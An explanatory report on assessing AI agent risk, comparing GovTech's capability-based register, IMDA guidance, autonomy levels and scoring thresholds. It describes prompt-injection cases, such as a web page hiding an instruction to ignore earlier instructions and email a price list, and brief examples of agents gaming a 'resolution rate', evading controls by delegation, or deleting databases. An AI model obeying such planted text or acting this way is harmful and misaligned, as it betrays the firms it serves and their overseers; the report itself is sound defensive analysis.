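# Assessing the Risks of AI Agents by Capability and Residual Risk

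## What is being measured when an AI agent's risk is assessed?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A company might use one to fix faults in its software, answer customers or pay invoices. Before switching the agent on, the company has to do a risk assessment, in which it judges what could go wrong and how bad it would be, chooses safeguards, and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Developers of the most capable AI models do a related assessment for rarer and far larger harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

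People in the field disagree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A company that reserves the word for fully independent systems could exclude from its assessments a coding assistant that asks before each step.

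There is more agreement about an agent's parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts with a model, usually a large language model, that interprets the request and plans the steps. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by writing to a file, querying a database or making a payment. IMDA also counts controls among the parts. These are technical or organisational measures that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, such as a limit on which files the agent can open or a rule that a person must approve its payments.

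### Three meanings of "capability level"

Writers on agent risk use "capability" for properties that can vary independently of one another.

An action capability is something the whole system has the tools and permission to do, such as run code or make payments. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (the GovTech framework) around capabilities in this sense. GovTech's *Introducing the ARC Framework* states that a capability requires both the action and the tool or permission behind it. An agent with access to a terminal but no permission to execute commands cannot run code, even if its model writes code well.

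An agent's autonomy level is the extent to which it acts without human direction or approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and operating environment, though they acknowledge that both can influence it. They give the example of an agent that has little capability, because its only tool is a calculator, but a high level of autonomy, because it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

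Model ability is how well the underlying model performs difficult or dangerous tasks when somebody tests it.

An AI agent's model ability and its action capability can differ widely, as two invented systems at one firm show. The first drafts letters. Its model is among the strongest available and could write working software or analyse a contract, but its tools only let it read past correspondence and save a draft for a clerk to send. The second pays suppliers. It runs on a small, cheap model that misreads a figure now and then, and it holds credentials for the firm's bank account, with permission to pay up to £5,000 at a time. The drafting system has much greater model ability, but the payment system has the more dangerous action capability, and its mistakes cost the firm money immediately. Autonomy is a separate setting, which the firm can change without changing either model. If a clerk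 has to approve each payment, the payment system keeps its bank credentials but acts alone far less.

IMDA similarly separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy, using four versions of a software-engineering agent as examples. The first can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them. The second can read any file without approval but cannot change anything. The third browses the web and edits files, with a person approving every step. The fourth browses the web and writes, tests and deploys code by itself.

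The GovTech framework separates capability from autonomy less clearly. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the framework, defines capabilities as actions a system can execute *autonomously*. Its "official communication" capability covers only messages that an agent publishes without human oversight, so adding an approval step would remove that capability from the agent's list. Feng and colleagues would treat the same step as a change only in autonomy.

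The three properties also affect risk differently. IMDA counts the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. Its list, which it does not present as complete, omits model ability. That property calls for caution partly because either too little or too much of it can raise risk. In ordinary deployments the problem is a weak model, and Khoo and colleagues list insufficient model capability and reliability as a risk in its own right. Strong models are the problem when it comes to the catastrophic harms that leading developers worry about.

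Usage data suggest that an agent's autonomy and ability also change separately in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, covers Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure passed 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that people give the models less autonomy than they can handle. This is plausible but uncertain, because the product and its users were changing over the same months. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five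 hours. That estimate measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, so it cannot be compared directly with how long the agent runs.

An agent's autonomy also does not show how risky its actions are. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4.

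### The five autonomy levels

Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plan and direct the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks in parallel | Edit the plan and the output; take over any task |
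| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work over long periods and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, request changes, pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a consequential action | Approve or reject; supply passwords; name in advance the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles itself | Read the activity logs; use an emergency off-switch |

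To show that the level is a choice, the paper keeps the model, tools and request the same and changes only the design. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 3, the agent drafts the research plan, revises it based on the user's comments, and asks which literature to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts the user mostly to get a login or an access key, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as an agent confined to a simulated environment.

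The levels are only a rough guide to danger. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 5 agent that can earn money unaided carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve", and they warn that bored users may approve without looking. They also count other AI agents as users, so a level 1 agent may be operated by software with no person involved. An organisation that relies on the level for human oversight therefore has to check whether the user is a person.

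### One risk, from first score to decision

Assessors usually describe a risk by its likelihood, the chance that the harmful event happens, and its impact, the severity of the harm if it does. Khoo and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical agent, Vibe Coder, which builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It puts each app into a staging environment, a test copy that the public does not use. One risk is that it could overwrite or delete files or database tables. This risk has an entry in their draft risk register, an organisation's standing list of risks that links each one to its source and controls.

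GovTech scores the impact at 3 out of 5 because the damage would stay within staging but still seriously harm the system's integrity. It scores the likelihood at 4 because other coding agents have failed this way. Replit's assistant reportedly wiped a production database during a code freeze, and another agent reportedly erased a developer's D: drive while clearing a cache.

GovTech's *For Governance Teams*, a guide to adopting the framework, defines the scores in words. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm to people. A likelihood of 4 means that the event is likely and that people have observed it in comparable systems, while a 3 means that it may occur under certain circumstances. Khoo and colleagues also describe these deletions as relatively rare and not easily reproduced, which would fit a 3 about as well as a 4. The score is a judgement, and another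 assessor could reasonably have given a different one.

These first scores express the inherent risk, meaning the risk before the controls under assessment are counted. Other protections may already be in place. Here the staging environment limits the impact score to 3, and the score would rise if the company connected the same agent, unchanged, to a live customer database.

The company in the example treats any risk that reaches 3 on both the likelihood and impact scales, so the risk of a bad deletion needs controls. The register lists three: withholding write access unless it is strictly necessary, requiring human approval for destructive changes, and keeping earlier versions of files so that the team can restore them. An agent whose job is to write files needs write access, but the team can restrict it to certain folders. Human approval lowers the likelihood of a bad deletion, while keeping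 earlier versions lowers only its impact.

The team then scores the risk again. Suppose it settles on 2 for likelihood and 2 for impact. These scores describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once controls are in place. A tired approver may still approve a deletion without checking it properly, and any work done since the last saved version would be permanently lost. Versioning also helps little if the agent has permission to delete the old versions. Khoo and colleagues add risks that come from combining capabilities. For example, Vibe Coder can also read the web, so a malicious page might feed it an instruction to delete.

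Whether scores of 2 and 2 are acceptable depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is willing to accept (some sources call this "risk appetite"). A firm that allows nothing above 2 on a test system would run the agent. A stricter firm would add controls, narrow the agent's job or drop the project. IMDA states that some risk will always remain, and leaves the decision to the organisation deploying the agent.

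### Three kinds of threshold

The company's rule of 3 on both scales is a relevance threshold, the score at which a risk must be treated with controls. A high score does not by itself bar the agent from use. The acceptance threshold, applied later, is the level of residual risk above which the agent may not be deployed. In the example, that level was 2.

A risk below the relevance threshold receives no specific treatment, so it remains at roughly its initial score when the agent goes into service. The organisation that sets the threshold therefore in effect accepts every risk below it, whether or not anyone signs off on those risks.

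A capability threshold applies to the model rather than its deployment. It is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Risk also depends on factors other than ability, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists several, including how many malicious actors want to use a model and how well prepared society is. But it argues that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A threshold on risk itself would require estimates of likelihood and severity, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to develop. Developers commonly use ability as a proxy for risk.

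At the hypothetical firm, the model behind the letter-drafting agent might well have crossed its developer's capability threshold, even though the firm's own assessment of the agent found little risk that needed treatment. The small model behind the payment agent would probably be far below any such threshold, but the firm would still be unwise to run that agent without controls.

### Why agents strain older assessments

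A predictive model, such as one that scores loan applications, turns inputs into a number that a reviewer can test against past cases. A chatbot produces text, which a person normally reads before acting on it. According to GovTech, agents shift the concern from bad text to actions in the world, and their failures are harder to anticipate and audit because the possible sequences of actions are so numerous and depend so much on context.

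An error at one step can also cause errors at later ones. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure and later orders far too much stock because of it. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, and people who must constantly approve requests stop paying attention to them.

According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), US guidance on model risk in banking, in the letters SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. TrustX's method is separate from the GovTech framework, which has the same initials.

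IMDA regards the underlying risks of agents as familiar risks from ordinary software and language models that appear in new places. Most agent activity also appears mild so far. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. However, the sample covers one provider's traffic, nearly half of it was software engineering, and Claude classified the calls. A low average also does little to help a firm whose agent makes one of the rare irreversible calls.

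The biggest change is in how much assessment is needed. GovTech accepts that an organisation can study one agent in depth, but argues that it cannot repeat this for every deployment, configuration change and new capability.

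## How does a list of an agent's capabilities become a list of risks and controls?

With GovTech's method, teams don't have to analyse their agents from scratch. A central governance team keeps a risk register. The team building an agent declares what the agent can do, and this determines which entries in the register the team must assess. Khoo and colleagues set out the method in December 2025. Their July 2026 conference version refers readers to GovTech's website for the register, which the agency can update there. IMDA's framework refers organisations to GovTech's framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

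### Where the risks come from

Khoo and colleagues trace every risk to an agent's components, its design or its capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. A vague instruction can leave it unclear what the user wanted, and an attacker can plant false information in the memory for the agent to rely on later. Design covers how several agents work together, what each has permission to do, and what the logs record. One agent's mistake may pass uncorrected to the next, or the logs may lack the detail an investigator needs to reconstruct a failure.

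GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* treats risks from components and design as "baseline" risks that apply to every agent. Its register has 18 of them, 11 for components and 7 for design. In practice, a team with a single agent can set aside three of the design risks, because they concern agents working together.

The other 28 entries come from capabilities, and a team assesses only the entries for capabilities its agent has. GovTech sorts capabilities into three groups: cognitive (how the agent plans and directs its work), interaction (how it deals with people and other systems), and operational (what it does to code, files and machines). GovTech's *Elements of agentic systems* lists twelve capabilities, while the paper lists thirteen because it separates text conversation from work with images and sound.

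| Group | Capability | Example | Entries | One of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turns a broad request into ordered tasks | 2 | The plan overlooks safety |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Gives subtasks to other agents | 2 | The agent delegates a task to get round a control |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Chooses between a search and a calculation | 1 | The agent picks the wrong tool |
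| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Converses, transcribes speech, makes images | 6 | The agent presents invented facts as true |
| Interaction | Official communication | Issues a press release without human review | 2 | The agent makes a promise the organisation cannot keep |
| Interaction | Business transactions | Pays a bill or books a service | 2 | The agent pays more than its authorised limit |
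| Interaction | Internet and search access | Searches the web and reads pages | 2 | A page contains malicious instructions |
| Interaction | Computer use | Moves the mouse, clicks and types | 2 | The agent discloses private data it sees on screen |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Calls a cloud service | 1 | The agent misuses an unfamiliar interface |
| Operational | Code execution | Writes and runs a script | 2 | The agent runs code with a security flaw |
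| Operational | File and data management | Edits files and queries databases | 4 | The agent deletes data |
| Operational | System management | Changes server settings | 2 | The agent misconfigures a server |

A system has a capability if any of its agents has it. GovTech's *For AI Developers* describes a fact-checking system with six agents, only one of which searches the web, and counts the whole system as having internet access. Some capabilities take judgement to identify. Khoo and colleagues do not count an agent as having "tool use" if its only tool is a search engine, because it never has to choose between tools.

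### Building a register entry

Each entry combines a source with a failure mode, which is the way the system goes wrong, and at least one hazard, which is the resulting harm. There are three failure modes:

- **Agent failure.** The agent goes wrong by itself, through poor performance, misalignment or unreliability. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* gives the example of a customer-service agent that refunds every complaint without checking it, because refunds raise its "resolution rate".
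- **External manipulation.** Somebody tricks the agent. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the last 30 days of messages to an outsider.
- **Tool or resource malfunction.** Something the agent depends on breaks or proves inadequate. In GovTech's example, a customer database begins to hang for 30 seconds at a time, and an agent working through 100 requests leaves failed transactions and inconsistent data.

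GovTech lists nine kinds of hazard. The four security hazards are harm to data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access controls. The five safety hazards are illegal activity (including work on weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation.

To build a risk entry, a governance team might start with file and data management as the source and agent failure as the failure mode. For example, an agent could repeatedly send a database the same inefficient query. The hazard is to the application and its infrastructure, since the database may stop responding. If the team keeps the source but changes the failure mode to external manipulation, a second entry could describe an attacker hiding instructions in a file that the agent reads. The two entries need different controls. A cap on the number of queries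 protects the database from overload, while scanning incoming files helps against the attacker.

The four components, three design elements and twelve capabilities make 19 items. Pairing each with three failure modes gives 57 possible pairs before anyone considers hazards. Some pairs make no sense. For example, Khoo and colleagues point out that a tool malfunction cannot really apply to instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and they say every entry in their draft has such support.

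This rule keeps teams from spending time on fanciful dangers, but it also means that a new kind of failure may not qualify until somebody has documented it. GovTech partly makes up for this by telling developers to look beyond the list and ask what the worst outcome would be if a capability malfunctioned or somebody misused it. It also allows entries for new risks with no known control. The development team must then decide whether to accept the risk as it stands.

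### From a malicious web page to its controls

One entry in the register is "prompt injection via malicious websites". Its source is internet and search access, its failure mode is external manipulation, and it is linked to all nine kinds of hazard.

Suppose a purchasing department uses an agent to compare suppliers. The agent searches the web, opens a page and adds its text to the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before choosing its next step. The page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI system to ignore its earlier instructions and email the firm's price list to a certain address. The model receives its real instructions and the page as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may follow the hidden instruction. The attacker needs no access to the firm's systems. The government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that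 agents inherit this weakness from language models. The register includes every hazard because the damage depends on what else the agent can do.

GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* gives three controls for this entry. The team should use a structured search service, which returns extracted text in fixed fields and so leaves less room for hidden instructions than a raw web page. It should add an input guardrail, a filter that checks incoming text for signs of an attack before the model reads it. It should also prioritize results from verified, high-quality sites.

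All three make a successful attack less likely, but none limits the damage if an attack succeeds. The team has to look to other entries for controls that do, such as narrower permissions or human approval. These controls matter because, as GovTech warns, guardrails trained on past attacks may miss new ones.

Each control has a level that determines how much freedom the team has:

- **Cardinal (level 0):** the team must adopt the control as written and cannot waive it.
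- **Standard (level 1):** the team may adapt the control, provided it does so meaningfully.
- **Best practice (level 2):** the team should consider the control, especially for a high-risk system.

The structured search service and the guardrail are cardinal controls, and the preference for reputable sites is a standard one. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* has 46 risks and 88 controls, of which 47 are cardinal, 29 standard and 12 best practice. Of the cardinal controls, a team has to adopt only those attached to risks that reach its relevance threshold.

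The levels are not entirely consistent. Human approval before "high-impact actions" is a standard control under the entry for a misaligned model, but human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is a cardinal control under the entry for choosing or using the wrong tool. A large payment could fall under both. GovTech's guide for developers, which uses an older version of the taxonomy, also recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach, which lets a team depart from a control if it gives a reason. This is hard to reconcile with cardinal controls, which nobody can waive.

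The links between risks and controls need checking too. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a software vendor's copy of the December 2025 register, lists several consecutive risks with controls that plainly belong to the next risk on the list. For example, the only control it lists for reproducing copyrighted material is a notice that an AI system wrote the message, and the only one for misusing an unfamiliar interface is software that checks code for bad style.

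The error also affects the malicious web page risk. GovTech listed escape filtering as a control for this risk in an earlier register, and Khoo and colleagues still do in the body of their paper. Escape filtering removes or neutralises anything in web content that could act as an instruction. The December register lists it under leaked payment credentials instead, so a team whose agent browses the web but makes no payments would not find it among its recommended controls.

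### Why list capabilities and not tools?

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for organising the register by capability. One is that there are too many tools, changing too quickly, to write rules for each one. They name four products that an agent could use to search the web, and note that a single GitHub connector lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Rules written for each product would soon be out of date and would contradict one another. A rule about internet access would still apply after a firm changed its search supplier.

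This argument is convincing, though the method does not entirely avoid tools. The register has four baseline entries for tools, and several of their controls concern which servers a team should trust under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Capabilities also let an organisation match its scrutiny to the danger. Khoo and colleagues write that "systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier", particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. The number of entries is a poor guide to that impact. An agent that only chats gets six capability entries, all for generating content, while an agent that only pays bills gets two, for business transactions. The assessor has to correct for this difference when scoring the risks, because it reflects how finely GovTech has divided each subject.

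Their last reason is that people without technical training can understand risks that arise from actions. A finance manager may not know what a vector database is but can see the danger in an agent that deletes records. The manager may also know better than the engineers which records matter. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better assessments. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework as a whole still needs empirical evaluation.

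### What a yes-or-no list misses

The GovTech framework records only whether an agent has a capability, although a single capability can cover very different degrees of access. File and data management, for example, includes both reading a folder and rewriting a database. GovTech's fact-checking system can only read, yet its developers still had to consider the entry on deleting files, which they dismissed by giving it the lowest possible scores. Dismissing one entry takes little work, but because the capability list doesn't distinguish degrees of access, it cannot show on its own which of two agents is more dangerous. A later framework, *AI-GRACE* (2026), draws on the distinction between capability and permission when it summarises what an agent has authority to do.

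The list also doesn't account for the model's strength. "Code execution" adds the same two entries whether the agent runs on a small model that writes short scripts or on a leading model that can build a whole application. The weak model will probably write more faulty code, while the strong one could do more damage if an attacker took control of it or if it pursued a goal of its own. The register has an entry for misaligned models, but its only entry about model ability is about models that have too little. An assessor can raise the scores for a strong model, but nothing in the code-execution entries prompts this.

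A firm that replaces its agent's model with a much stronger one will get the same capability list as before, and therefore the same controls. One cardinal control requires a person to review all code that an agent writes before the code runs. A reviewer can manage this when the agent writes a few short scripts a week. A stronger model may write more than the reviewer can read, and its mistakes may be harder to spot, so the review could become a formality.

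Risks from combinations of capabilities are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent can read web pages, open confidential files and send messages outside the firm. An attacker could use a web page to instruct the agent to find a file and send it out. The register has entries for the malicious page and for the exposure of sensitive files, but none for how the first can lead to the second. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* quotes a warning that the danger grows if the agent can also run code, because attackers could then make it run code on their behalf.

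Khoo and colleagues know about these combinations and leave them to the assessment of residual risk. A full list would be unwieldy, since twelve capabilities make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A careful assessor can allow for combinations when scoring, for example by giving the malicious-website entry a higher impact if the agent holds bank credentials, but an assessor who scores one line at a time could easily miss them. The team also assesses residual risk only after choosing its controls, so it may discover a dangerous combination late, when the agent is harder to redesign.

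A team could look for the worst combinations earlier without checking all 66 pairs of capabilities. Three capabilities have their own prompt-injection entries: internet access, computer use, and file and data management. Official communication, business transactions, code execution and system management let an agent do serious damage quickly. Pairing each of the first three with each of these four gives twelve combinations to examine. This would miss some risks, such as the theft of a file through an ordinary web request, but would cover many of the ways an outsider's text could lead to a harmful action.

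### Starting from the attacker

Threat modelling, a standard practice in computer security, starts with how someone could attack a system. Two organisations have adapted it for agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, groups threats by the part of the agent they target, such as its reasoning, memory, tools or identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO framework goes through a system's architecture layer by layer. According to GovTech's *Comparison to other frameworks*, users of OWASP's approach choose controls to match the threats they find. For example, if an attacker could misuse a tool, users isolate the tool and cut its permissions.

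OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents, which LatticeFlow also reproduces, puts the malicious web page under "Agent Goal Hijack". This risk covers prompt injection along with deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents and poisoned data. OWASP groups attacks by what the attacker achieves, while GovTech has separate entries for instructions that arrive through websites, screens and files. GovTech's entries show developers which input to protect, but OWASP's broader category can cover a new route into the agent without a new entry.

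Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is very complex, especially for developers without security training, and that its controls rely heavily on human oversight. The first objection is reasonable, but the second also applies to their own register, which calls for human approval of sensitive messages, destructive changes to data and all agent-written code.

A method that starts from attackers is also less suited to failures without one, such as the agent that refunded every complaint. *ARCvisor* (2025), a paper on GovTech's own assessment tool, similarly criticises a tool based on MAESTRO for leaving out safety risks. But GovTech's register lists capabilities as separate entries, and an engineer tracing an attack from a web page to a bank account has to follow how they connect. GovTech recommends using its own framework to select controls, together with OWASP's for detailed threat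 analysis and testing. Using both makes most sense for agents that read outsiders' text and also take actions that are hard to reverse.

### Measuring by degree

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed categories of any kind suit agents poorly because the relationship between people and an AI system keeps changing. They propose placing each system on three continuous scales. Decision authority is the extent to which the system, rather than a person, makes the decisions. Process autonomy is the extent to which it runs without human intervention, similar to Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. Accountability is how responsibility for the results is divided. Adjustable cut-offs on these scales would then define categories, much as doctors define "overweight" as a body mass index of 25 or more and "obese" as 30 or more.

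The scales can show changes that a capability list cannot. In one of Engin and Hand's examples, a hospital introduces a system that only advises doctors. The doctors come to trust it and eventually almost never override it, so in practice the system makes the decisions. Its capability list would be unchanged, because nobody has altered its software or permissions. Engin and Hand suggest that the hospital track how often doctors override the system. They also identify thresholds at which oversight should change. For example, when people can no longer check every output, the organisation should move to statistical audits.

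The rate at which doctors override the system's advice may fall because they have stopped paying attention or because the advice has improved. The hospital would have to check a sample of cases to find out which.

Khoo and colleagues doubt that organisations can measure the three scales accurately or set the cut-offs well. Engin and Hand accept that reliable measures need extensive research, but answer that credit scoring also developed gradually from early proposals into a working system. But a lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid and can adjust its cut-off, while most organisations have seen too few serious agent failures to do the same. The scales also come with few specific controls, and none of the scales directly measures how strong the model is. A firm could still benefit from the idea without adopting all three scales, by keeping GovTech's register and also recording how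 often its staff reject what the agent proposes.

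## Where is the threshold set, and how much does moving it change?

The risk register lists dozens of risks, and few organisations have time to treat them all. Each organisation sets the relevance threshold according to its risk tolerance and applies controls only to the risks that reach it.

In the two examples for which GovTech has published full scores, switching between the agency's three suggested thresholds changes the list by one risk at most, so a cautious organisation's list would be about as long as a bold one's. But both examples are agents that mainly read and write text. For an agent that handles money, the same switch can change most of the list.

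### The scales

GovTech recommends scoring impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, which it considers detailed enough without making assessors agonise over small differences.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Catastrophic: a loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, severe regulatory violations or criminal liability | Very high: almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems; an attacker needs only basic access |
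| 4 | Severe: a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, some reversible harm to people, or major damage to reputation | High: likely; people have observed it in comparable systems; an attacker needs only common tools |
| 3 | Moderate: a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, minor reversible harm such as stress, or dissatisfied customers | Moderate: may occur under certain circumstances, or with a moderately sophisticated attacker |
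| 2 | Minor: a loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Low: unlikely but possible; needs specific conditions, insider knowledge or a more capable attacker |
| 1 | Negligible: minimal consequences or none | Very low: rare; needs a highly unlikely combination of factors or extraordinary resources |

From 2 upwards, each impact score covers losses about ten times as large as the score below it. The likelihood scale has no percentages or time period, so it is unclear how to score an agent that makes the same small mistake every week. If each mistake costs $9,000, its impact is a 2, but a year of them costs $468,000, which would be a 4. Assessors in the same organisation should at least agree on whether they are scoring a single mistake or a year of them.

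GovTech tells organisations to adjust the scales to their own circumstances. This makes sense, since a $50,000 loss might ruin a small shop but make little difference to a bank. But adjusting the scales also lets an organisation loosen its threshold without changing the rule. If a bank multiplies every money band by ten, a $500,000 loss falls from a 4 to a 3, and some risks that would have needed controls no longer do.

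The scores also depend on where and how the organisation uses the agent. Khoo and colleagues suggest judging impact by the field of work, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. An invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but not in legal work. To judge likelihood, they consider how easily someone could reproduce the failure and how much access an attacker would need.

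IMDA lists similar factors without numbers, and it puts access to external systems under both impact and likelihood, so a single design decision can raise both. An agent with such access can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, which raises the impact. Outsiders can also attack the agent more easily, which raises the likelihood.

### The suggested rules

GovTech illustrates three levels of risk tolerance:

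- **Conservative** (healthcare, finance, law and government): treat a risk if both scores are at least 3, or if its impact is at least 4, whatever the likelihood.
- **Moderate** (online shops, software services and professional services): treat a risk if both scores are at least 3.
- **Aggressive** (internal tools and early-stage startups): treat a risk if its impact is at least 4 and its likelihood at least 3, or if its impact is 5, whatever the likelihood.

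There are 25 possible pairs of scores. The conservative rule covers 13 of them, the moderate rule 9 and the aggressive rule 8.

The moderate rule can be looser than the aggressive one. Suppose an attacker with extraordinary resources could take over an agent and empty the company's bank account, which gives an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. A hospital using the conservative rule and a startup using the aggressive rule would both treat this risk, but an online shop using the moderate rule would not. GovTech explains the moderate rule as a balance between speed of innovation and customer trust, which gives no reason for the shop to leave untreated a rare but catastrophic risk that the startup would treat.

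One argument for leaving such risks untreated is that almost any agent with network access could conceivably cause a disaster, and controls for every possible route would take effort away from likelier problems. But assessors have little evidence to support a likelihood of 1, because they have seen few cases or none. A company that prefers the moderate rule could add the startup's condition that any risk with an impact of 5 needs treatment. This would require treatment for only two more pairs of scores, and each rule would then cover everything that the next looser one does.

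GovTech's guide also gives two examples that don't match these rules. It suggests that a conservative financial institution might treat risks with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 2, and that a technology startup might set the minimums at 4 and 2. A bank following the first example would treat a risk scored 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood but not the emptied bank account. Under the earlier conservative rule, it would treat the emptied account but not the other risk.

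### Multiplying the scores

Some assessors multiply impact by likelihood and compare the product with a single cut-off. GovTech Singapore does this in its Fact Checker example, where the team treats any risk that scores above 9.

The emptied bank account has a product of 5, and so does an event with negligible consequences that is almost certain to happen. Any cut-off on the product must include both or neither, but a rule that uses the two scores separately can have a condition for severe impacts. Separate scores don't help without that condition, since the moderate rule also leaves out the bank account. To include the bank account, the team would have to lower its cut-off so that a product of 5 was enough, and the rule would then cover 17 of the 25 pairs. Multiplication also treats rankings as quantities, so a loss above $1 million counts as only five times worse than a negligible one.

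One advantage of multiplying impact by likelihood is that it accounts for small losses that happen constantly. A loss with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5 has a product of 10 and gets treated, but none of GovTech's three stances would cover it.

A team could also misjudge how strict the Fact Checker example is. GovTech describes its threshold as "3*3", which looks like the moderate rule, but keeps only risks that score higher than 9. A risk with 3 for both scores would need controls under the moderate rule but not in this example.

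### Two agents under different rules

Khoo and colleagues apply their method to Researcher, a hypothetical agent that writes reports. It clarifies the scope of a user's question, plans the research, searches the web and compiles what it finds. In the paper's main text, 38 risks apply to Researcher and 10 of them are relevant, which leads to 17 controls. The company's threshold is an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4.

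An appendix to the paper gives scores for 28 risks. This table shows how many risks have each pair of scores.

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Impact 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Impact 3** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Impact 2** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Impact 1** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

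With these scores, 9 risks are relevant under the company's own threshold, one fewer than reported in the text. They are a model too weak for the job, tools that don't check their inputs, errors that spread from one agent to the next, undesirable content, unqualified advice, controversial content, invented facts, malicious websites and unreliable websites.

GovTech Singapore staff built Fact Checker to check claims against the web and an internal knowledge base. GovTech scores 35 risks for the system and treats 6. Four of the 6 are ways someone else's text could manipulate the system, and the other two are invented facts and unreliable sources.

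Recalculating both examples under other rules gives these results:

| Rule | Pairs of scores covered, out of 25 | Researcher: relevant risks, out of 28 | Fact Checker: relevant risks, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Moderate | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Aggressive | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Product above 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
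| Impact at least 3, likelihood 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The conservative, moderate and aggressive rules give almost the same results because few risks have scores near the cut-off. The conservative and moderate rules disagree only about risks with an impact of 4 or 5 and a likelihood of 1 or 2, and neither agent has any. The aggressive rule drops one risk from Researcher's list, controversial content, which has an impact of 3. For Fact Checker, the highest product of impact and likelihood that GovTech excludes is 6 and the lowest it includes is 16, so the team could have set its cut-off almost anywhere in between and treated the same 6 risks.

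Moving the threshold further does change the results. If the company behind Researcher lowered its likelihood threshold to 2, it would also have to treat the risks of copyrighted content and of plans that fail to meet the user's requirements. If it raised the threshold to 5, it would have to treat only the risks of unchecked inputs and invented facts and the two website risks. It would then have no required controls for an agent that gives unqualified medical or legal advice.

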